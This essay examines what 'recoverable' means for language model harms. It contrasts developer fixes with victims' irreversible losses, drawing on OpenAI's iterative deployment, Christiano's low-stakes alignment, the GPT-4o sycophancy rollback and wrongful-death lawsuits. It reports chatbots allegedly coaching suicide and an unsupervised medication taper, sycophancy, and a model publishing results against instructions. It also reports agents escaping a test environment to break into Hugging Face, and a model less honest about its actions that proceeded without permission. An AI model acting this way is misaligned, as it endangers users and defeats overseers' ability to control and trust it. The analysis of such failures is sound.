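# Recoverable for the developer, irreversible for the people harmed: what "recoverable" means for language model harms

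## What does it mean to call an AI harm recoverable?

In the ordinary sense, a harm is recoverable when the person who suffered it can get back what they lost. But when people call the harm done by large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) "recoverable", they usually mean that the company responsible can correct the model and that society carries on. Some of them contrast this with an AI catastrophe such as human extinction, after which nobody would be left to correct anything. They conclude that catastrophic risk differs in kind from present harm, a view referred to here as the discontinuity claim. Critics reply that some of the people already harmed are dead, and that correcting a model can't help them.

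Two public statements, made five months apart, show the disagreement. On 11 April 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spoke on stage with Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conferences. The Singju Post published the transcript as *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI, Safety and Power* (2025). Anderson asked about people who had left OpenAI's safety team, and Altman pointed to the company's track record with about a tenth of the world using its systems. Anderson was worried instead about a power that grows exponentially until "we may wake up one day and the world is ending", and he wanted to know whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly. Altman agreed that this mattered. He said that the stakes rise along the curve and that one had to care about safety all along it. He also said OpenAI learned to build safe systems by "deploying them to the world"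 and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low", a policy usually called iterative deployment.

Adam Raine, who was 16, took his own life on the day of that talk. In written testimony to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Raine, 2025), his father quoted Altman's remark about the stakes and asked, "low stakes for who?" He told the subcommittee on 16 September 2025 that ChatGPT had coached Adam towards suicide for months, an allegation the family has also made in court.

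In context, Altman's "relatively" compares present systems with more powerful future ones. Anderson had just raised the end of the world, and a person can believe that a single death is terrible but still a smaller harm than that. Raine left out the comparison and introduced the quotation with "we should", which turns an account of how a company learns into a recommendation. But his question does not depend on either change, because saying that the stakes are lower now than they will be later leaves open how high they are now, and for whom. Earlier in the conversation, according to The Singju Post, Altman had named bioterrorism, cyberattacks, and self-improving models that slip out of control as the large risks. He put most other worries under "a lot of other stuff", giving disinformation and models saying things that people don't like as examples. The death of a teenager who had confided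 in a chatbot does not fit easily into either group.

Raine asked OpenAI to either guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son had used. He hoped to spare other families an "irreversible loss", though withdrawing the model could not undo his own.

### Recovery by the developer, the injured person and society

Altman and Raine were talking about different parties. *Developer-side recovery* means that the developer restores its system to acceptable behaviour by updating the model, rolling it back to an earlier version or withdrawing it. *Victim-side recovery* means that the injured person becomes at least as well off as before the harm. *Society-wide recovery* means that society survives the event, still has working institutions and can still change course.

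Suppose a man describes a wild mushroom to a chatbot, which tells him it is safe to eat. He eats it, but it is a death cap. The poison destroys his liver, and he survives only because he gets a transplant. The developer learns of the case the next morning, and by evening the chatbot refuses to say whether any wild mushroom is edible. This is a patch, which here means any change to a deployed model, or to the product around it, that is meant to stop a harmful behaviour from recurring. If the patch works, the developer has recovered within a day, and society had nothing to recover from. The man will still need anti-rejection drugs for the rest of his life, however good the patch is.

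If the mushroom had been milder, he might have been ill for one night and recovered before the developer did, without its help. A victim can also recover when the developer cannot. An open-weight model has public parameters, so anyone can keep and run a copy that the developer cannot change. If such a model gives a woman bad tax advice and the tax office later refunds her penalty with interest, she is roughly as well off as before, but the faulty copies on other people's computers still give the same advice.

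So neither the developer's recovery nor the victim's implies the other. Both depend on society-wide recovery, but it does not depend on them. If institutions collapse for good, there are no engineers to write patches and no hospitals or courts to help the injured, whereas institutions survive a single death. This asymmetry gives defenders of the discontinuity claim considerable support, but it does not show that the man with the new liver has recovered.

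### Reversible, remediable, compensable, survivable

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and much confusion about recovery comes from sliding between them.

A change is *reversible* if someone can put the earlier state back. The clearest cases come from computing, and even there the conditions are strict. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) examines AI agents, programs in which a language model edits files, alters databases or sends messages through software tools. It classifies their actions by what the party taking the action could restore afterwards. Under this classification, exact restoration is possible only if that party has a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without anyone else's intervention, and if no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A public message therefore fails the test even if its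 sender can delete it, because its readers may remember it. The researchers also found that restoring a whole file from a saved copy, after a second writer had added to it, recovered the original text but erased the second writer's work.

The same project shows how much the label depends on who applies it. Sufi, a co-author, reviewed 150 tools from the project's draft registry and rated 148, with an AI proposing most of the ratings. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry, and 67 placed the tool in a higher class, meaning harder to undo. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences partly to assumptions about who might have observed an action and who could repair it. Because a co-author did the review and an AI proposed most of the ratings, it cannot settle which labels are right. But it suggests that "reversible" is incomplete without saying by whom and from whose point of view, even in a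 domain where the earlier state is often a file on a disk.

Injuries to people seldom permit that kind of reversal, but many can be remedied. Most broken legs heal, and after some months the patient walks as before. *Remediable* is the better word for such harms, and it has a settled definition in the field of business and human rights. The main standard in that field is a set of Guiding Principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, which do not legally bind companies. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN's guide to interpreting them, lists three things that make an impact severe: its gravity, the number of people it affects, and its "irremediability". Irremediability covers "any limits" on restoring the people affected to a position at least as good as the one they were in before the impact.

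Under this definition, irremediability depends on the position of the person affected, not on whether the company has repaired its product. Because "any limits" count, it also comes in degrees, and an injury may be mostly but not fully remediable. The United Nations uses "remedy" broadly, to cover apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, punishment and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. A patch is closest to the last of these. A company can therefore provide several real remedies for a harm that remains irremediable, and a bereaved family can accept an apology and a change to the product while consistently saying that nothing has been restored.

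A harm is *compensable* if money or some other benefit can make up for it. Often that is all people mean when they say a company has "made it right". The United Nations treats money as relevant to whether a harm is irremediable only to the extent that it can provide for restoration. Repaying a stolen sum may restore the loss completely, while payment for a lost liver can buy care and comfort but can't restore the liver. Waghmare and Sufi add that even if someone can later compensate for an action, it may do serious harm in the meantime.

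*Survivable* is the weakest of the four words and the easiest to misuse, because it can be used without specifying who survives. A fatal accident is survivable for the manufacturer and for the country. Even a society that survives may not achieve society-wide recovery as defined above, because it might be left with arrangements it could never again change. The mushroom case shows how the four words differ, since the man's injury was survivable and is compensable and partly remediable, but is not reversible.

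### What "irreversible" can usefully mean

Calling a harm irreversible whenever nobody can reverse it makes the term too broad, a problem the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has discussed in several papers. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows in one direction. A user can never get back an hour wasted on a chatbot's wrong directions. If the term covers both that lost hour and a death, it can't be used to identify which harms deserve special caution. Sunstein describes two ways to give it a more specific meaning.

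One of them is forward-looking and comes from economics. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators who face an irreversible harm, but lack information about its size and likelihood, should buy an "option" by paying something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later, when they know more. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a product will bring benefits worth 30 but has a one in ten chance of causing a loss of 200 that nobody can undo. Immediate release has an expected value of 30 − (0.1 × 200) = 10. Now suppose that a delay costing 5 would reveal whether the danger is real, and the firm would then release the product only if it was safe. Waiting is worth (0.9 × 30) − 5 = 22, so the firm should wait. But if someone could undo the whole loss for 20, immediate release would be worth 30 − (0.1 × 20) = 28, and the delay would be a mistake.

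The answer depends on the figure entered for the bad outcome. A firm will get something like the 28 if it enters the cost of its own patch, and something like the 10 if it enters what the user stands to lose. Raine's question to Altman can be read as asking whose loss the calculation included.

Option value explains why one might pay to avoid an irreversible loss before it happens, but not what makes the loss of a child different from the loss of 200 units of anything. The other approach in Sunstein's paper explains that difference by using "irreversible" for losses that are qualitatively distinctive, or even unique. The loss of a child is distinctive because, unlike money, a particular person can't be replaced by anything of the same kind.

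Courts already use a similar idea. A judge must normally find a risk of "irreparable harm" before granting a preliminary injunction, an order that holds matters in place until trial. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, suggests that some harms are irreparable because they are irreversible, meaning that nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or that what can be done is not enough, or perhaps that outsiders can never know whether it is enough. The last possibility fits psychological injury well. He mentions privacy and discrimination as well as the environment, so the legal idea is not limited to large environmental losses, such as the loss of a forest or a species.

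Sunstein also distinguishes irreversible harm from catastrophic harm and gives each its own precautionary principle. A single death is irreversible without being a catastrophe for society, while society may recover from a catastrophic financial crash in ten years. Anyone defending the discontinuity claim therefore needs to say more than that catastrophe is irreversible, since a single death is too. They also need the premise that catastrophe destroys society's own ability to recover.

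"Irreversible" also changes meaning between fields. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense, and asks what sort of thing each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. He was examining writing on sustainable development and the precautionary principle, but the same questions apply to AI harm. A physicist who calls the mixing of milk into coffee irreversible is describing the process without judging it. A doctor who calls a patient's blindness irreversible also implies that it is bad and that current treatments can't reverse it. People who call an AI harm irreversible nearly always use the word more as the doctor does, so they should explain why the loss is bad and what remedies exist.

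Few writers define "reversible" or "irreversible", if environmental science is any guide. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) found 91 articles that made substantive use of these terms, 74.7 per cent of which gave no definition. It distinguishes a categorical sense, in which no reversal is possible, as with extinction, from a relative sense, in which a change is irreversible over some period that matters to people. The relative sense needs a stated timescale, and for an individual the natural one is a lifetime. For example, a slander that the public forgets in thirty years is reversible for a society but effectively permanent for a woman of seventy.

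Severity has to be judged separately from permanence, since burnt toast is permanent but does not matter. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) treats reversibility and duration as attributes that change how serious a harm is, which presupposes that there is a harm. The useful term here is therefore *irremediable*, which describes a serious harm that no feasible measure can make good for those who suffered it. What is feasible depends on the time and place. A better treatment may make an irremediable injury remediable, but only for patients who can get it. Death is irremediable whatever its cause, and whether a chatbot caused a particular death is a separate question that needs different evidence.

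## Why do developers and safety researchers treat present harms as recoverable?

Developers who call present harms recoverable start from the fact that testing before release can miss rare faults. In an invented example, a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations. A developer that tries 10,000 conversations before release has only about a one in ten chance of seeing the fault. If it then releases the model to everyone and notices the fault after 100 million conversations, about 1,000 people will have received the advice. If it first opens the model to a small group and watches closely, it has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault within 300,000 conversations, in which about three people will receive the advice. Longer laboratory tests would also help, but only to the extent that testers type what real users will type, which they can't fully know in advance.

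### Learning from release

OpenAI sets out this reasoning as its own approach in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person) to arrive in one sudden step. In that case, developers would learn little about the step from weaker systems, and could only practise for it by treating each system with more caution than it seemed to need. OpenAI says it took that approach when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and infers that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Under those conditions, it says, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

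The company also expects society to learn. In the earlier statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, regulate it, and work out collectively what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". Altman repeated that phrase in his 2025 remark on stage. In both cases, the party that learns and recovers from mistakes is the developer or society at large.

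OpenAI acknowledges harm to individuals in its range of risks, which runs from "affecting one person", through painful setbacks for humanity, to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It uses the word "irrecoverable" only for the last of these. Because the range is based on how much of humanity a failure affects, it has no separate category for a loss from which one person cannot recover.

The doctrine is conditional, because OpenAI accepts that the risks of some future model may be unacceptable even given its benefits. In that case, it might test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed. OpenAI also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

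Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's account of its past. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that he pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually, which was already iterative deployment. If he is right, a developer can be cautious and still learn from release, and GPT-2 is a poor example of an alternative to iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage also thought the new statement tilted the company towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This objection to the burden of proof applies to small harms as well as large ones.

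The size of each stage also matters. The first group in the example above was small, but Altman was describing a product that about a tenth of the world used. If each of those users had one conversation a day, a fault that appeared once in a million conversations would affect about 800 people a day. The developer also learns only from the failures it notices. A user who follows bad advice and falls ill may never connect the illness to the advice, let alone report it.

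The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, criticizes the doctrine on different grounds. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, the uncertainty is a reason to wait, since nobody could learn from that failure. One could accept this argument and still think that present chatbots are good systems to learn from, because it does not address mistakes that kill one user and that the developer can still learn from.

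### Pauses and safety cases

Since July 2026 OpenAI has kept its doctrine of iterative deployment but added more checks before release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods, which misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks rather than single actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." This is OpenAI's account of its own repair, but it shows iterative deployment under favourable conditions, with few users and someone watching who could stop the model.

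Even in that case, not everything could be undone. The model had published some results on a public website against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The leak seems to have harmed no one, and the method was a good one, but the leak was not reversible by Waghmare and Sufi's standard.

A more serious incident became public the same month, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The failure therefore harmed an outside organisation before any release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest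 models intended for release for two weeks, and was holding back its largest planned run. The company reported "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored models used.

In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

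A safety case moves the burden of proof in the direction Brundage wanted, because the developer must argue for continuing. But the September guidelines covered only training, not the deployment of models to users, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to the public. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability.

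OpenAI now relies less on correcting errors afterwards when they could spread before anyone stopped them. It has also shown that laboratory tests can find failures that matter to ordinary users. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and continued with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI learned this without any harm to the public. The case for learning from public release is therefore strongest for failures that depend on the variety of real users, and weaker for those a developer can trigger in its own tests.

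### Low-stakes decisions and retraining

Some safety researchers use "low stakes" in a more exact sense. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only the system's average behavior then matters, over a period much longer than its overseers need to collect new data and retrain it. They don't have to foresee every tricky case. When users begin to ask new kinds of question, the system may do badly until the overseers train it on the new cases and it adapts. Its mistakes in the meantime matter little in total because no single decision matters much.

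Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), assumed low stakes to isolate one research problem. A system may go wrong because its designers trained it towards a bad objective, or because it behaves badly in situations that its training did not cover. If the stakes are low enough for overseers to correct bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as it appears, researchers can concentrate on finding a good objective. Christiano does not claim that any chatbot on the market meets this assumption.

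The assumption can be stated mathematically. Suppose the system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ (rho) be the largest loss in expected utility that any one decision can cause if the system behaves well from then on, and let k be the number of decisions before the system can act on what it has learned from an error. Errors can then do at most about ρk of damage before retraining takes effect. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that was aligned throughout, within a constant multiple of ρk√T.

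If the constant and ρ are 1 and k is 100, the shortfall after a million decisions is at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is at most 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000, or 0.01 per decision. The permitted average falls to a tenth, which is why Christiano can say that the gap eventually becomes small relative to what is at stake, even though the permitted total grows tenfold.

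Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind when the learning problem is convex, which roughly means that training can't get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano argues only that it is reasonable to expect something similar there.

In the case of the man who ate the death cap, the chatbot's advice to him is decision t. The developer adds the case to the training data, and from decision t + k onwards the chatbot handles such questions properly, so later decisions contribute less to the shortfall. But the procedure never returns to decision t. The man's loss stays in the total, which already allows for some loss during learning and would be the same if a thousand people had each lost a thousandth as much. "Recoverable" here describes the training process, which can bring the system's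 later decisions back towards those of an aligned system, whereas the man's own recovery depends on surgeons and a donor.

Whether his case counts as low-stakes depends, as in the option-value example, on whose loss is counted. The loss of his liver is small relative to a whole society and many millions of conversations, but measured by his own utility, ρ is close to everything he has, so the situation was high-stakes from the start.

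Christiano says low stakes require that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. An output that let a system do so would make ρ enormous, because later good behaviour could not restore what people had lost. He also warns that a world of small decisions could still be unsafe, since it could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that nobody understood. The incidents of 2026 cast some doubt on whether AI systems meet the first requirement, at least inside OpenAI's research systems. The company has since built a control that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control doesn't retrain a faulty model, but it limits how many decisions the model makes before its overseers can act.

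### Who bears the cost of learning

In the opening example, release in stages exposed three people to dangerous advice instead of 1,000. Those three never agreed to let the developer learn from what happened to them, and the lesson mostly benefits later users and the company that sells them the improved model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a related accusation in a lawsuit by California's attorney general, who alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development before safety. A court has yet to rule on the claim. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of playing with "our lives".

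Drug trials show that learning in stages can come with protections. A new medicine usually goes to a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds, then often thousands, because tests on cells and animals can't reveal everything it does to people. OpenAI gives the same reason for releasing models. But drug researchers must tell each volunteer about the known risks and get their consent, and volunteers may leave at any time. In many large trials, an independent committee reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping if the drug is doing harm. Many countries also require insurance or another way to provide for injured volunteers, although US federal rules generally require only that researchers say whether compensation is available.

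OpenAI's training guidelines contain something like stopping rules. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that each senior reviewer can veto a training run, that a run pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time, and that OpenAI must tell affected third parties about a serious incident as soon as possible. These rules respond to what a model does in training, whereas a clinical trial's committee monitors what happens to the patients. Similarly, the first tasks ITPro lists for the four outside assessors OpenAI has appointed concern models, training runs and safeguards, and don't include following up injured users.

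Defenders of iterative deployment can say that the comparison is too strict. People don't sign consent forms to try a new car or search engine. Manufacturers meet whatever standards apply, warn buyers of known dangers, and can be sued over defects. That approach seems right for a model that writes spreadsheet formulas. A chatbot in which people confide about their health or despair is closer to the drug, because the same use that attracts people can seriously harm them.

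Defenders can also argue that delaying a release leads to deaths. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI expects AI to help people understand their health and to speed up drug development. If a model would lead 1,000 people a month to seek treatment in time, 6,000 people would miss that chance during a six-month delay, and a developer that counted only the three people injured would badly misjudge the effect of releasing it. This is a strong reply to the charge that early release does more harm than good, provided that the benefits come from the release in question. A company can let chemists use a model to design medicines without offering it to teenagers as a companion.

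The argument from delay is much weaker on consent. The people who die waiting did not consent to wait, as its defenders may point out, so no policy has the agreement of everyone it affects. But most people think that harming someone needs more justification than failing to help. Medicine largely works that way. Regulators make patients wait for trial results, and when a dying patient receives an unapproved drug early, it is normally because the patient or family asked for it.

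If some failures appear only at scale, the developer could not have found them simply by testing for longer. This also supports the calculation in favour of release, since a fault found among a few users will not injure many more. But it shows only that somebody has to go first, not who that should be or on what terms. If anything, it strengthens the objection about consent, because a developer that expects real use to reveal failures knows before release that some early users will encounter them, and could warn them.

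The reply that users benefit too comes closest to meeting the objection. An adult who knows that a chatbot makes serious mistakes but keeps using it because it is useful has accepted some risk, as a driver has, so the reply partly answers the objection about consent. If every user can expect to gain more than they risk, each would have had reason to agree if the developer had asked. But having reason to agree is weaker than agreeing, and a surgeon who operated on a conscious patient without asking could not use it as a defence. The reply also doesn't address the consent of people who bear the risk but may never have used the product, such as the target of a fraud that a criminal wrote with a model's help, or a person whose private details somebody else typed into a chatbot. For them, it answers only the objection that the product's total harms outweigh its total benefits.

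A public decision could legitimately expose bystanders to risk without each person's consent. People accept speed limits they voted against, and OpenAI writes that societies will have to find ways of "democratically deciding" about the trade-offs that AI brings. Altman and Brockman similarly favour democratic decisions about how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities, though InfoCom notes that their proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. People would have to actually make such a decision beforehand, knowing that some of the early injuries might be theirs.

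A developer could recruit adults for the first 300,000 conversations, explain the dangers, fix in advance the number of failures at which it would stop, and pay for the care of anyone injured. This would answer much of the objection about consent while keeping the release staged. But the volunteers would probably be healthier and warier than the people most at risk, and they would include no children and few adults in crisis. Drug trials that exclude children and pregnant women have the same problem. Some failures would still appear only after general release, among people who had not agreed to the risk.

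## What does fixing a model repair, and what does it leave unrepaired?

The developer of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, can usually stop a failure that has reached the public, but nobody can do so for every copy of an open-weight model. The developer of a hosted model can change its instructions, filter its answers, train it further, go back to an earlier version, limit who may use it, or withdraw it. These fixes differ in speed and depth, but they all affect only the model's future answers.

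### How developers fix a hosted model

The quickest fix is usually to change the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before each conversation and that users don't normally see. The model follows the new instructions from its next answer. In April 2025 OpenAI changed a model's system prompt on the same day it concluded that the model was misbehaving, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But changing the prompt doesn't change the model itself, so the old behavior may return in situations that the instructions don't cover.

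An output filter is a separate program that checks answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A developer can tighten an existing filter quickly, but a filter for a new kind of harm needs examples to learn from and tests for false alarms. Filters work best when the problem is visible in a single answer, such as a page of copied song lyrics. A harmful plan that develops over several weeks is harder to catch because each message may look harmless. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that Adam Raine's family accuses OpenAI of using blocking technology against requests for copyrighted material but not against conversations about self-harm.

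Further training changes the model itself. OpenAI says it first trains a model on examples of good answers, then scores the model's own answers using reward signals and trains it to make high-scoring answers more likely. It then runs automated tests, has experts check the model by hand, and tries it with a small number of users. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks, although an urgent repair could presumably go faster. Training may also be unreliable. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025), OpenAI said that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones.

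A rollback restores an earlier version that the developer has kept, so it brings back behaviour the developer already knows, including any faults that version had. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about a day. Retirement removes the model altogether. It can take effect immediately, but the developer chooses when to do it and often gives users notice.

Age limits change who can talk to a model without changing the model itself. OpenAI (2026) said in January that it had introduced age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18, in most markets. Such limits can take a long time to introduce. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, over her teenage son's relationship with one of its chatbots. The company introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers that December. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would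 end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. The full restriction came 13 months after the lawsuit but less than four weeks after the announcement, so technical difficulty in carrying out the decision explains little of the delay.

Even a successful fix doesn't change the answers a model has already given. Users can still reread them, and when a user continues an old conversation, the model uses the earlier messages in writing its next reply. Someone halfway through a bad plan that the model helped write may therefore keep following it after the fix.

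### The rollback of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company watched early use over the weekend and had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on 28 April it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a 29 April post in which Altman said that free users already had the old version back and paying users would follow.

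That is fast for a product of this size, and the type of fault probably helped. Excessive flattery shows up in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a great many people could notice it. A fault that appears only when someone with a particular illness asks about a particular drug could last much longer before anyone recognised a pattern.

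OpenAI could also have stopped the update before release. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated test results looked good and the users in the trial liked the new version. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". Its early explanation was that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The trial also measured such ratings, so OpenAI was partly testing the model with the same kind of feedback that had helped to make it sycophantic.

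The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's longer account to a good "outage postmortem", the report that engineers write after a service goes down. The comparison fits OpenAI's side of the episode, since the company had its service back to normal by Tuesday, but a user who had quit a job on Saturday because ChatGPT praised the idea would still have been out of work.

OpenAI then promised to improve how it tests models, approves releases and announces updates. A developer that stores conversations could also search those from a faulty period for dangerous advice and warn the people who received it, just as a medical laboratory that has misread a batch of samples can contact the patients and test them again. The search would intrude on private conversations, and the warning would come too late for anyone already hurt. But for someone still following the advice, the warning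 might do more good than the rollback.

The rollback was also limited because it only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. Adam Raine died on 11 April, 13 days before the faulty update began to go out, so any contribution GPT-4o made to his death came from a version that predated the update.

### Bowen Wan and the retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI next removed GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers objected, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some users had become attached to the model's people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each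 day and that newer models now had the warmth that users who liked GPT-4o wanted. The announcement did not give safety as a reason.

Bowen Wan reportedly died on 12 February 2026, the day before the removal. She was a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon and had had epilepsy since age 14. Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) says that, according to the complaint, she began considering changing her medication after Amazon told her in November 2025 that it would lay her off. She feared that the drug, lamotrigine, was affecting her speech and would make it harder to find work.

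Her parents allege that GPT-4o then produced a daily schedule that cut her dose from 400 milligrams to nothing in roughly 25 days, without any doctor's approval, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They also say that it told her not to mention the reduction at a medical appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that might have revealed it. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found, according to Mint, that she had expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times. She described confusion, lost time and feelings like those of her past seizures. In her last exchange, on 11 February, she asked about a headache, and the chatbot allegedly replied that it was part of her brain's recovery.

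IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The family's claims are unproven, and OpenAI had not answered them in court when the article was published. A court may have to decide whether the taper caused the death, because people who take their medication as prescribed can also die suddenly from epilepsy.

OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. According to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), the company also said that newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

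OpenAI announced the retirement two weeks in advance and withdrew the model the day before acquaintances found Wan's body on 14 February, so the retirement was not a response to her death. Her parents say she took her last dose on about 10 February. If so, a 25-day taper would have begun around 16 January, and OpenAI would have announced the retirement about halfway through it.

"Discontinued" also needs a qualification, because the retired models would remain available through the API, which lets other companies build products on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The reply gives people who use ChatGPT itself some reassurance about the future, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI should have offered the model to Wan in January.

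On that question, the reply may even help Wan's parents. If the newer models that OpenAI calls safer include those already in ChatGPT in January 2026, the company was offering GPT-4o when it had a safer alternative. If OpenAI had kept to its August 2025 decision to withdraw GPT-4o, Wan would have been using a different model when she planned the taper. Nobody knows whether that model's answers would have been better or whether she would have followed them. OpenAI also had a respectable reason to bring GPT-4o back, since paying customers had asked for it and many of them used it for harmless things such as creative writing.

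Only a small share of users still choose the old model, but 0.1 per cent of 500 million users is 500,000 people. Those who keep choosing an old model when a newer one is the default may also be unusually attached to it. Wan's parents say that by 2025 she was sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week, so counting users could badly understate how much some of them relied on it.

### How many people a fault injures before the fix

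If the rate of injury is constant, the expected number of people injured before a fix is the number of users multiplied by the weekly injury rate and by the number of weeks until the fix takes effect. For example, if a chatbot has 500 million weekly users, a fault seriously injures one in every 10 million of them each week, and the developer takes three weeks to find and fix it, the expected number is 500,000,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000,000) × 3 = 150 people. The number of users is the figure OpenAI gave in 2025, but the injury rate is invented and is not an estimate for ChatGPT.

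The table shows how the total changes with the rate and the delay. Its five-day column uses the approximate length of the April rollback episode.

| Serious injuries each week | 5 days | 1 week | 3 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 million users | 4 | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| 1 per 10 million users | 36 | 50 | 150 | 600 |
| 1 per million users | 357 | 500 | 1,500 | 6,000 |

At the middle rate, a developer that cuts the delay from three weeks to one spares 100 people from injury. That is a strong reason to work quickly, but 50 people are still injured in the first week. Halving the injury rate before release would spare as many people as halving the delay, but sparing everyone would require a rate of zero.

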